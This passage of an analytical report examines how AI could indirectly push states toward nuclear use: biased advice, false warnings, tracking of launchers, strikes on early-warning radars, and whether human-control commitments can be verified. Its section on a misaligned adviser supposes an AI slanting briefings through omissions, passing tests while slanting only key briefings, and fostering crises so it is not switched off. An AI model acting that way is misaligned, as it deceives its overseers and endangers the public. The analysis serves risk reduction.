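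The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent. The smaller strike seems to have looked moderate next to the larger one. This is good evidence that a list of options can change a decision even when every number in it is correct. A model that listed a very destructive option first, for completeness, could make a "limited" nuclear strike more attractive.

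The survey supports the claims about people better than the claim about AI, because it did not involve AI. The small gap between 31.6 and 27.6 per cent might also have a simpler explanation than numbing. Many people probably reject nuclear strikes on cities whatever the number of deaths, and some may accept anything that saves American soldiers, so neither group would change its answer. The participants were also not leaders, who would have had advisers to argue with.

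Another objection is that leaders have always misjudged things. Georgia Tech (2026) points out that worries about automation bias in targeting are not new, and that American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of intelligence mistakes. AI might also relieve the information overload that Slovic and Lin fear, since summarising large numbers of reports is one of the things language models do best. That is a real benefit, but a summary leaves out most of the material, and software decides which parts the leader will not read.

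Slovic and Lin are probably right that accurate information is not enough and that a war could happen without any AI wanting one. They have not shown how much AI adds to a problem that people would have anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is less worried about AI, but its title also describes much of Slovic and Lin's argument. Their case is stronger on the commitments to human control. A human remains in charge throughout their scenario, so the war could happen even if a government kept its promise on launch authority.

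### If the adviser is misaligned

A bad briefing could result from an ordinary error, a bias that many models share, or deliberate steering by a misaligned AI. Different checks catch each of these problems.

An error like the misidentified cargo can skew advice in either direction, but it tends to show up in testing, and a second analyst or another model will often catch it. A shared bias skews every model's advice the same way. If models from several companies all tend to answer threats with threats, as those Payne tested did, a second opinion from another model will only make the first look more reliable. Testers can still find the bias by comparing models with human experts, as Lamparth and colleagues did.

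Deliberate steering is harder to detect. A model that slanted its advice to serve its own aim could pass tests and slant only important briefings. It could do this without writing anything false. In the invented example, it would only have to leave out the report about the brigade's earlier movements, and an officer who checked every sentence against its source would find nothing wrong.

An AI that wanted to survive or gain influence would have a strong reason to prevent a full-scale nuclear war, which would destroy the power stations and data centres it runs on. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would set out to cause such a war. But an AI could still cause one unintentionally if it wanted a crisis, perhaps because a government in a crisis is less likely to switch it off, and misjudged how far the crisis would go.

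A misaligned model's aim could also be mundane. If training rewards a model when officers rate its advice highly, it may learn to give them the bold, confident options they like. Nobody would have intended this, so it would be a form of misalignment, even though the model would not be aiming for war.

There is some evidence that current models do things their makers did not intend. Biddle recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. Biddle thinks observers were too quick to see bad intentions in this, and that ordinary military use is the more pressing danger. Breaking into a network to complete a task is also very different from slanting advice over several weeks without anyone noticing, and no known incident comes close to the latter.

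For a misaligned adviser to bring about nuclear use, at least four conditions would have to hold:

1. **Access.** The model would have to write or filter material that reached the leader, preferably through several offices. The Pentagon's plans make this quite plausible for intelligence and conventional planning. There is little public evidence of it for nuclear planning.
2. **Trust.** The people who read its work would have to rely on it without going back to the original reports. A long record of good advice would encourage this.
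3. **A crisis.** In peacetime, a briefing that favoured a nuclear strike would meet disbelief, and people would have time to find out where it came from.
4. **No independent source that contradicts it.** The leader would have to hear nothing convincing from satellites, allies, diplomats or the opponent that conflicted with the model's account.

The four conditions are not independent, so giving each a low probability and multiplying them would understate the danger. A crisis leaves people less time to consult other sources, which makes them rely more on the adviser they already trust. An adviser with enough access might also help create the crisis, for instance by making each of the opponent's moves in a conventional war look slightly more threatening than it was.

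Decision-makers could guard against bad advice by consulting competing models. In March 2026 a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said that he wanted models from all the leading companies because "I need redundancy", according to Fortune (2026). He seems to have been thinking of suppliers that might withdraw, but decision-makers could also use several models to check one another's advice. The three models Payne tested behaved quite differently in the same games, so they would not always agree. This helps less if all the models receive the same filtered reports, or if staff pick the answer they prefer.

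Leaders may also be sceptical of AI-generated advice. A president can ignore any briefing, and the cadets rejected most of the AI's wrong advice. But general suspicion does not separate good advice from bad, as in the Vincennes incident. A leader who distrusts every briefing will also reject one that correctly explains why the launchers moved.

The best defence against slanted advice from a model is probably to keep separate channels of information that bypass it. An analyst who reads the raw reports could remember a brigade's habits. A call to the opposing leader might be unpersuasive, but it would at least give the president another explanation. These channels take time and money, though, and duplicate work that the software appears to do well, so a military that is trying to move faster will be tempted to close them.

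Current evidence suggests that it would be very hard for a misaligned AI adviser to cause a nuclear strike with a single dramatic briefing. It would be easier to cause one by gradually distorting decision-makers' understanding of a conventional war, because militaries already use AI in conventional warfare and nobody would treat its output as nuclear advice.

### Which commitments cover advice

| Commitment | Does it cover advice? | Is it enough for a human to approve the advice? |
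|---|---|---|
| Joint text of 2022 (United States, Britain, France) | Yes, as part of "informing" | Only on a loose reading of "control and involvement" |
| American promise of a human in the loop | Yes, as part of "informing" | Probably |
| British promise of June 2022 | Not explicitly | Yes, if political leaders still decide |
| Lima statement, 2024 | No | Yes, if a human makes the final decision |
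| US section 1638 | No, only execution | Yes |
| Russian statement, 2026 | Possibly, as part of the "field of nuclear weapons" | Only if human judgment is "decisive" |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Partly, for AI in nuclear command systems | Probably, if a human asked for the advice |

The joint text and the US commitment cover AI-generated advice most clearly. But even they might not cover a model that analyses a conventional war, because its summaries would inform a nuclear decision only if the war led to one.

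A leader who approves a machine's recommendation satisfies every commitment about who makes the decision. An officer who signed the hypothetical briefing after confirming that every sentence was true would probably also satisfy the commitment to keep a human in the loop. But to control what the president learned, the officer would have needed to know about the brigade's earlier movements, which the software left out, and none of the commitments requires anyone to check for omissions.

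## Pressure from outside the nuclear command system

An opponent's AI can push a leader toward using nuclear weapons even if it supplies none of the information or advice the leader relies on. Suppose one country uses AI during a conventional war to find the other's mobile nuclear missile launchers. The other country's president learns of this from a spy, fears that the missiles will be destroyed by morning, and fires them. A human makes that decision, and neither country uses AI in its nuclear command system.

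Each government's commitment to human control covers its own nuclear decisions, but not how its conventional forces might affect a rival's. In practice, nuclear and conventional forces are hard to separate. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that American early-warning satellites are used to detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and that Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead.

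### Finding launchers and submarines

Mobile launchers and submarines are meant to survive a first strike, but AI could make them easier to find, mainly by searching satellite images and sonar recordings much faster than people can.

There are far more satellite images to search than there used to be. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that two French satellites of the 1980s and 1990s could photograph a given place once a day. The company Planet does so six times a day on average with 21 much smaller satellites, and plans to reach 30. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts an argument that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, combined with drones and other aircraft, would be enough to track mobile launchers in real time.

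Suppose that a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour. It could travel 160 kilometres between satellite passes if there were six evenly spaced passes a day, 32 kilometres if there were 30, and 16 kilometres in 24 minutes. Aircraft might search an area that small, but a missile could not hit the launcher without knowing where in the area it was. An intercontinental missile would also take about half an hour to arrive, and the launcher could drive another 20 kilometres in that time. The attacker would have to track each launcher until the warhead landed, or use so many warheads that the launcher's exact position didn't matter.

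Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, came to a similar view of China's DF-31 missiles. Li doubted that a proposed American system of radar satellites could track them persistently, but thought the American arsenal was so large that their survival was still not guaranteed. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that other scholars have vastly underestimated how hard tracking is because they assume, in effect, that crews operate their launchers badly. Crews that expect surveillance can time their moves, hide in tunnels or send out decoys.

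Submarines are even harder to find. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that no algorithm can fully overcome the noise of the ocean, because software that misses fewer submarines also raises more false alarms. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. American ones can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Chinese and Russian ones are easier to detect, but they stay closer to home, where defenders can lay their own mines and sensors and new technology helps them more than it helps a distant attacker. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

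An attacker would also have to destroy nearly everything. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the chances were independent, the chance of destroying all of them would be

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 per cent.

Against ten launchers it would be about 60 per cent. (A weakness shared by all the launchers, such as a flaw in their radios, would improve the attacker's odds.) This fits SIPRI's judgement that large and varied arsenals will probably stay fairly secure, while small ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. Glaser (2025) concludes in *The end of MAD?*, the introduction to a set of studies on these technologies, that even the United States has "poor and declining" prospects of limiting the damage from a major power's retaliation.

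AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposite view. It accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s if one country had a large lead in AI. This is a more serious worry than faster image analysis, because such research might produce sensors and weapons nobody has thought of yet. Stefanick thinks noise and deception will constrain new sensors too, but that forecast, made in January 2025, can hardly account for everything AI might invent in 20 years.

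### From fear to launch on warning

If a state's leaders think their missiles might not survive an attack, they have a reason to adopt launch on warning, even if the missiles would in fact survive. AI that one country uses only for conventional surveillance could therefore make false alarms in another country far more dangerous.

There is good evidence that countries fear losing the ability to hide their nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers. Even in the United States, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for mobile land-based missiles because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warned that pressure on China's submarines might lead the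 country to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

It is much less clear that AI has changed any country's launch posture. China appears to be moving toward launch on warning, and Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of its missile force, wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. But China would have reasons to make this change without AI, including the accuracy of American conventional missiles, and Su and colleagues say that nobody has yet directly linked AI to such efforts.

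States also have safer ways to respond, such as building more launchers or hiding them better, but these take years. In a crisis, leaders can change only the orders they give to their existing forces. A country without good warning satellites could not rely on launch on warning, and might be more tempted to strike first. The researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could encourage riskier postures and shorten response times even if it never undermined deterrence. Over the next few years, that seems more likely than a perfect disarming strike.

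### Conventional strikes on nuclear command

AI-guided weapons can also damage the systems that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack or order a response. An attacker that only wants to win a conventional war may strike a radar because it guides air defences. If the radar also warns of nuclear missiles, the defender loses some of its ability to detect them and cannot rule out that this was the attacker's aim. Its leaders may then fear that a nuclear strike will follow without warning.

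Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. AI helped the drones recognise targets and navigate in contested areas. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI sees this as a sign of concern about Ukrainian drones.

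Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such strikes evidently don't lead to nuclear war automatically. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to see a damaged radar as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. The same damage would look more threatening if a nuclear-armed state had caused it.

A navy hunting ordinary attack submarines near the Chinese or Russian coast might threaten a missile submarine without meaning to. For this reason, Stefanick cites advice that American decision-makers consider limiting operations against Chinese missile submarines, even if that means giving up some of their conventional advantage.

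A misaligned AI would need much less access to create pressure in this way than to forge a launch order. If it helped to draw up conventional target lists, it could add a radar that also warned of nuclear attack and truthfully describe it as part of the enemy's air defences. Officers would still approve the list, so the conventional strike would remain under human control. An officer who knew about the radar's nuclear role could catch the problem, whether the AI had added the radar deliberately or it was listed through an ordinary error.

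### Less time to decide

The speed of conventional operations is a separate source of pressure. When software shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it, a commander can strike many more targets in a day. The other side's leaders then have to judge each attack and the intentions behind it while the next ones are arriving. They may decide in advance how to respond, or let officers closer to the fighting decide.

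SIPRI expects this to be most dangerous for states that keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, such as Russia and the United States. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. They would have less time if they brought the two together in a crisis.

AI shortens some deadlines but not a missile's flight time, which depends on speed and distance regardless of who or what chose the target. The India–Pakistan conflict of 2025 is a good example of how easily people confuse these two kinds of deadline.

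### The strike on Nur Khan

In May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after an attack at Pahalgam in Kashmir, in which Pakistan denied involvement. The fighting grew to include missiles, drones and artillery. According to *Stability Under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026), the two militaries ended it by reaching a ceasefire through direct contact, helped mainly by American diplomacy. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* says the cross-border strikes lasted four days.

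One of India's targets was Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. India hit it with the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. He called this "a dangerous situation" (The Week, *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan*, 2025).

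The strike and the location of the base are well documented. The claim that India meant to threaten the command centres is only an inference, since Nur Khan is an important air base in its own right and was one of 11 military installations that India targeted.

Sanaullah, a politician with an interest in presenting India as reckless, is the only source for the figure of 30 to 45 seconds, and *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* treats it as unverified. Still, the figure is plausible. The BrahMos flies at up to about three times the speed of sound, roughly a kilometre a second, so it would cover the last 30 to 45 kilometres in that time. Ground radars often cannot detect a low-flying missile much further away than that.

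AI's role in the strike is the least well-supported part of this account. Su and colleagues write that the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but their source, *Crisis by Confusion*, from the Pakistani research centre CISS (not the CISS at Tsinghua), is much less definite. It says that India is "reportedly" exploring such upgrades, although its conclusion refers to "AI-enhanced guidance" as if the missile already had it. Its author, Zahir Kazmi, advises the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The article also mentions reports that India used Akashteer, an AI-enabled system, during the fighting, but Akashteer is for air defence and would not have guided a missile to Rawalpindi.

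Even if the BrahMos missile did use AI, its speed and the short distance would explain the 30 to 45 seconds. The doubt about whether its warhead was nuclear also had nothing to do with AI. India classifies the missile as conventional, but CISS argues that it could carry a small nuclear warhead and that some of the aircraft that launch it belong to India's nuclear command.

Pakistan could wait for the missile to land and see what kind of explosion followed, as it evidently did, rather than decide on a nuclear response within 45 seconds. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen and Korda, 2025) estimates that the country has about 170 warheads, and one missile could not have destroyed them all. Pakistan's leaders would have had to decide within that time only if they had feared that a strike on the command centres would leave nobody able to order a response.

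Pakistan had also waited in March 2022, when a BrahMos missile that India said it had launched by accident crashed 124 kilometres inside the country. Akhtar argues that deterrence did not collapse in the 2025 crisis, but that India now tests the lower levels of escalation, assuming Pakistan will absorb the punishment. Pakistan's restraint could therefore make another strike near its command centres more likely.

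AI may matter more next time. Su and colleagues think the short warning time gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. If software classified an incoming missile in five seconds, officers would have perhaps half a minute to check the classification, and could do little more than accept or ignore it.

### Proposals that would reach further

None of the existing commitments deals with any of these three pressures. The agreement on military AI that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting comes closest, because it would apply to conventional strikes, but it would still allow an attack on an early-warning radar if a human officer approved it.

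The most direct proposal is to keep AI-enabled weapons away from nuclear command systems. Su and colleagues suggest that states ensure that drones and uncrewed underwater vehicles never carry nuclear weapons or attack nuclear infrastructure. This would deal with strikes like Ukraine's, but a radar destroyed by a missile without AI is just as alarming, so it would make more sense to protect the sites from every kind of weapon. States would also have to tell their rivals which sites to avoid, in effect giving them a list of targets, and might put ordinary air defences next to protected radars to shield them from attack.

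Rules of conduct may be easier to agree on than bans. Su and colleagues point to the US-Soviet agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). New rules could cover how autonomous vessels behave near missile submarines. Su and colleagues also propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. A hotline would have been too slow to use before the missile hit Nur Khan, but it could help in the hours after such a strike, when leaders are deciding what it meant.

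Kazmi proposes separating nuclear and conventional forces so that neither carries out the other's missions. Pakistan announced a separate rocket force for conventional missiles in August 2025. Kazmi also wants India and Pakistan to notify each other of cruise missile tests, as they already do for ballistic missiles, and to require human oversight of any AI used in targeting. Separation would help even if neither side trusted the other's software, because a defender who knew that a missile never carried nuclear warheads would have less to work out in 45 seconds. However, India would have to give up some flexibility, and Pakistan would have to believe that India had done so.

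Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association would first have nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would not stop anyone from tracking launchers or bombing radars, but it would give leaders more time to find out what kind of attack they faced. The states that most fear losing their weapons would find this hardest to accept, and AI-aided tracking may increase the number of states with that fear.

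## Whether the commitments can be defined and checked

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze their launchers for long-range nuclear weapons at current numbers. He puts these at fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China if one counts silos that are still empty, and about 96 for Britain and France combined. He thinks the five countries could check one another's launcher numbers from a distance, but nobody could check a promise of human control that way.

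Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can watch a country build submarines and silos or test missiles, but people develop AI indoors, mostly for civilian purposes. On-site inspectors would hardly do better, because they would have to read the code actually running on a computer to know what it did, and a determined government could easily disguise that code's purpose. Even an honest inspection would soon be out of date, since technicians can install a different program the same day, much faster than a country can build a missile silo. And no government is likely to admit a rival's inspectors to its nuclear command system, because learning how the system works would also teach them how to disable it.

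The human side of the promise is even harder to observe. Suppose that software labels possible missile launches correctly 99 per cent of the time, and an inspector watches an officer handle 100 of its labels. A careful officer would reject any wrong ones, and a careless officer would approve everything. But the chance that the software makes no mistakes in that sample is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent,

and in that case both officers approve all 100. If the software is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. So the better the software gets, the harder it is to tell judgement from habit by watching.

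A government can test its own officers by inserting false readings into exercises and counting how many they reject, but it is very unlikely to share the results with a rival.

### What a promise can do without inspectors

Lin still calls the existing statements "useful and helpful", and a promise that outsiders cannot check may influence the people who have to carry it out, probably most in procurement and training. An official who writes the specification for new warning software can cite the 2022 commitment when asking for a display that keeps satellite and radar data apart, and an instructor can cite it when asking for drills with false readings. But the present wording also lets another official cite it for a system in which an officer just forwards the result. Contractors will not have a standard to build to until someone turns the principle into requirements.

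A public commitment also gives people grounds to refuse. An engineer told to remove the warning teams from the system can object that this would break the government's promise, which is less risky for the engineer's career than objecting on personal grounds. But a superior can answer that a political commitment isn't law, and that "involvement" is vague enough to cover the new design. In a crisis there would be no time to argue. Refusal is more likely to work years earlier, in a planning meeting, where the objector only has to persuade a few colleagues to delay.

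The third possible effect is to impose consequences for a breach, which requires someone to discover it. Automated launch systems need programmers, contractors and officers, any of whom may reveal a breach. If the chance of exposure were 5 per cent a year, the chance over twenty years of service would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. But exposure in year fifteen would come too late if the system failed in year three, and a leader who expects to lose a war may not care much about reputation. A more awkward problem is that a government that has kept its promise can't prove it, so a false accusation may harm it as much as a true one, which weakens the incentive to keep the promise. Published policies of the kind that resolution 80/23 requested would help a little by giving other governments something specific to ask about.

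### From principle to safeguards

The November 2026 issue of Arms Control Today carried two calls to go beyond the general promise of human control. Darryl Scarborough argues in the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) that human launch authority will mean something only if cooperative security agreements turn the principle into "operational safeguards". Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, says the main danger is indirect and comes from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes "what commanders believe to be true". In September, he said he hoped Trump and Xi would begin turning the Biden–Xi principle into concrete measures at their next meeting. The two presidents have since met twice without announcing any such measures for nuclear command.

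Several more specific proposals exist:

| Proposal | Who would act | Indirect path it would narrow |
|---|---|---|
| List of functions closed to AI | Nuclear-armed states, in parallel or by treaty | Slanted advice on targets and responses |
| Warning channels without AI | Each state's military | False warnings |
| Minimum time for decision | Each state, preferably together with its rivals | False warnings and rushed advice |
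| Numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch | The United States and China first | Errors in warning and advice |
| National fail-safe reviews | Each government, with independent reviewers | Potentially all, including intelligence from a conventional war |
| Shared definitions | The five nuclear-weapon states | Depends on what they agree "informing" includes |

### Closing some functions to AI

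Kimball would keep AI out of selecting targets, both in nuclear war plans and after a nuclear war has begun ("adaptive" targeting). The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) adds that states should not attack one another's nuclear command systems through computer networks, plant corrupted training data, or use AI to falsify data about the readiness of nuclear forces. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wrote the framework with the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai after three years of meetings among experts from the five nuclear-weapon states.

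Lin offers tests instead of a list. AI is less risky when mistakes matter little, companies already do something similar, and people have time to review the output and a known right answer to compare it with. It is also less risky when the rest of the system works without it and someone can limit the damage if it fails. Predicting which missile parts will wear out passes nearly all of these tests. The invented briefing about the twelve launchers fails most of them, since the officers had an hour and nobody can look up an opponent's intentions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2025) reports that presenters at a workshop likewise worried less about output that people can check without time pressure.

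Lin and Kimball disagree about using AI to choose nuclear targets. Lin considers it fairly acceptable for choosing targets in advance, because planners have time to review its suggestions, and objects mainly to choosing them in real time. Kimball would exclude both. Lin has the better argument if planners actually redo the AI's work, but a ban is simpler to state and obey. Also, a president who opens the Black Book of strike options in a crisis can't tell how carefully anyone checked it.

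Like the commitments, a list of nuclear functions would fail to cover a language model that summarises reports from a conventional war.

### Separate channels and more time

If AI helps to detect threats, the Future of Life Institute wants its results compared with a second source of information. Like Kimball, it also wants an "air gap", a physical separation between the warning system and the launch system. The air gap would stop software from sending a launch order by itself, but a president who believed a false warning could still order a launch. Only the second source would reduce that risk.

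That source has to take its data directly from a sensor. In November 1979 someone inadvertently loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then showed a realistic attack. Lin thinks that an AI responsible for combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken it for a real attack, because a good training tape imitates everything the sensors would report. A second program reading the same computer would have made the same mistake, but a radar crew looking at its own screen would presumably have seen no attack. The institute suggests backup algorithms trained on different data, but these are only a partial substitute for people because they could still receive the same false input.

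Extra channels help only if there is time to compare them, so a government could promise to spend a minimum time on any launch decision. An hour of checking would take longer than a missile's half-hour flight, so promising it would amount to giving up launch on warning, much as Kimball proposes. A ten-minute minimum would still allow launch on warning, but it would use up most of the thirteen minutes a president has after radar confirmation, and a president who believed warheads were coming would be tempted to break the promise.

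A state can also gain time by changing its forces. Lin notes that a country without missiles in silos would have no need to launch missiles before an attack could destroy them, though he does not take a position on whether the United States should scrap its own silo missiles. Satellites could show whether a state had emptied its silos. The easiest measure to verify therefore regulates missiles rather than software. It is also among the hardest to persuade states to accept, particularly a state that doubts its other weapons would survive.

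### A numerical limit on risk

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that governments should focus less on the human's place in the system and more on how likely the whole system is to cause an accidental launch. Its model is the regulation of American nuclear power. Regulators used to prescribe safety features, such as backup systems, without explicitly considering how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The commission's example of this kind of rule is a requirement that a parachute open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it.

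Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then to set a numerical limit, such as a chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Other states could join later. Each state would choose its own safeguards and estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram that traces a fault through every safeguard that might stop it.

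With invented numbers, suppose that software reports an imaginary attack once a year. An automatic cross-check misses 1 in 100 of these reports, officers who look at the source data miss 1 in 100 of those that get past it, and the leader acts on 1 in 100 of the warnings that remain. The yearly risk is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000,

which is ten times the limit. Now suppose that the officers see only the processed result and miss half of the errors that reach them. The risk rises to 1 in 20,000. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, and the promise of one does not distinguish between them, but the calculation does. This is the best reason to take the proposal seriously.

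It is much less clear that anyone could trust the answer. To show by observation alone that the risk was below 1 in 10,000,000 a year, with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 30 million years without an accident. The figure would have to come from multiplying estimates, a method that Saltini and Pan acknowledge does not account well for human behaviour and organisational culture. They reply that governments that find they cannot calculate the risk, or make it small enough, will at least have learned that human control is not a sufficient safeguard. That is a fair reply, but it supports doing the research more than it supports setting a numerical limit in a treaty.

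The method also suits some dangers better than others. An event tree has to start from a fault, but a leader's picture of a war may become distorted gradually, without an identifiable fault. The tree's probabilities describe chance failures, not a misaligned AI that chooses when to act. Each government would also calculate its number in secret, so a rival could check it no more easily than the promise it replaced.

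### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how a state's nuclear systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026 Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that every nuclear-armed state needs a new kind of review that accounts for AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that people make the central judgements, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Williams thinks AI may have undermined all three assumptions. Many nuclear operators don't understand the most advanced AI models, whose developers generally don't understand nuclear operations.

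Such a review could examine the use of AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, which most of the commitments do not cover. Reviewers with the right clearances could trace an item in a president's briefing back to the original reports, identify which programs had filtered it, and run the drills with false readings. This would not require a treaty, foreign inspectors or an agreed definition of "informing".

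The obvious weakness is that a government would be reviewing itself. Officials could choose friendly reviewers or shelve an unwelcome report, and rivals would learn little more than that a review had taken place. A review would also soon be outdated if the military replaced its models every few months. Still, this proposal requires less from other countries than any of the others, and a government that wanted to keep its own promise would have good reason to start with it.

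### Agreeing on words

The five nuclear-weapon states have compiled a joint glossary of nuclear terms, and the Future of Life Institute proposes adding AI to it. Shared definitions matter because the five do not all mean the same thing by nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers primarily to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for detecting threats, planning and making decisions. A joint promise about AI in NC3 could therefore cover the president's briefing in the United States but not in China. Shanahan adds a distinction within the American system, between the authority to direct nuclear forces and the hardware and software that carry that authority. AI can affect either one, and a promise that protects the authority may not protect the hardware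 and software.

Kimball would go further and have nuclear-armed states regularly tell a standing group of government experts which AI tools they use in nuclear command and what precautions they take. The reports would be hard to confirm, but questions from the other experts might at least expose vague answers.

### Secrets and useful AI

Governments have two main objections to precise rules. The first is that the rules would reveal secrets. The Future of Life Institute, which supports more openness, concedes that it "may be utopian" to demand transparency about algorithms from countries that are rivals and sometimes adversaries. Secrecy is a strong reason not to publish how a warning program works or when it fails, but a much weaker reason to reject rules about what people do. For example, a government would tell an enemy very little by announcing that one crew reads the radar data before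 any software merges it with the satellite data.

The other objection is that rules would block useful AI. Lin argues that a state would have to weigh any agreement against the capabilities it gave up, without knowing whether its rivals had given up theirs. Some of those capabilities would strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously evaluates the people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as debts or drug use, and AI could flag cases for a human to review. It could also help identify people at the door by the way they walk. A ban on all AI in the nuclear system would exclude both uses, which is a good reason to keep the rules narrow but not to reject them altogether.

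Governments may also want to wait until they know what AI can do for them. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that the desire for flexibility and the speed of change are real obstacles, but considers them "frequently overstated". Militaries adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. And because much of the technology comes from private companies, some of the standards for testing it are already public, and negotiators could refer to those without discussing a classified program. This last argument is persuasive for ordinary reliability tests, but less so for tests of whether officers can catch a false warning of nuclear attack, because no company has a standard for that.

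### The five states' talks in autumn 2026

The natural place to discuss all this is the "P5 process", the informal and infrequent consultations that the five nuclear-weapon states have held since 2010. Their officials met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, with France as chair, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). They did not publicise the meeting, and diplomats described it only anonymously. By November, none of the five governments had disclosed what they discussed or whether they agreed on anything.

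AI may have come up, but there is little sign that it was a priority. In April, the French foreign minister listed the year's subjects as reducing strategic risks, ending the production of material for weapons, the nuclear test ban, and talks on strategic stability. The first could include AI. In early 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the official process did not cover AI in nuclear weapons systems at all. The mood in October was also poor. In the same week, a senior American official gave a public presentation repeating accusations that China and Russia had conducted secret nuclear tests, which several diplomats called "confrontational".

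The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in November is a second possible forum. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the summit did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts in their arsenals first. Beijing and Washington have had no arms control meeting since late 2023, so this could be an opening. But the dialogue leaves out Britain and France, the two governments besides the United States that promised to keep humans involved in "informing" a launch decision.
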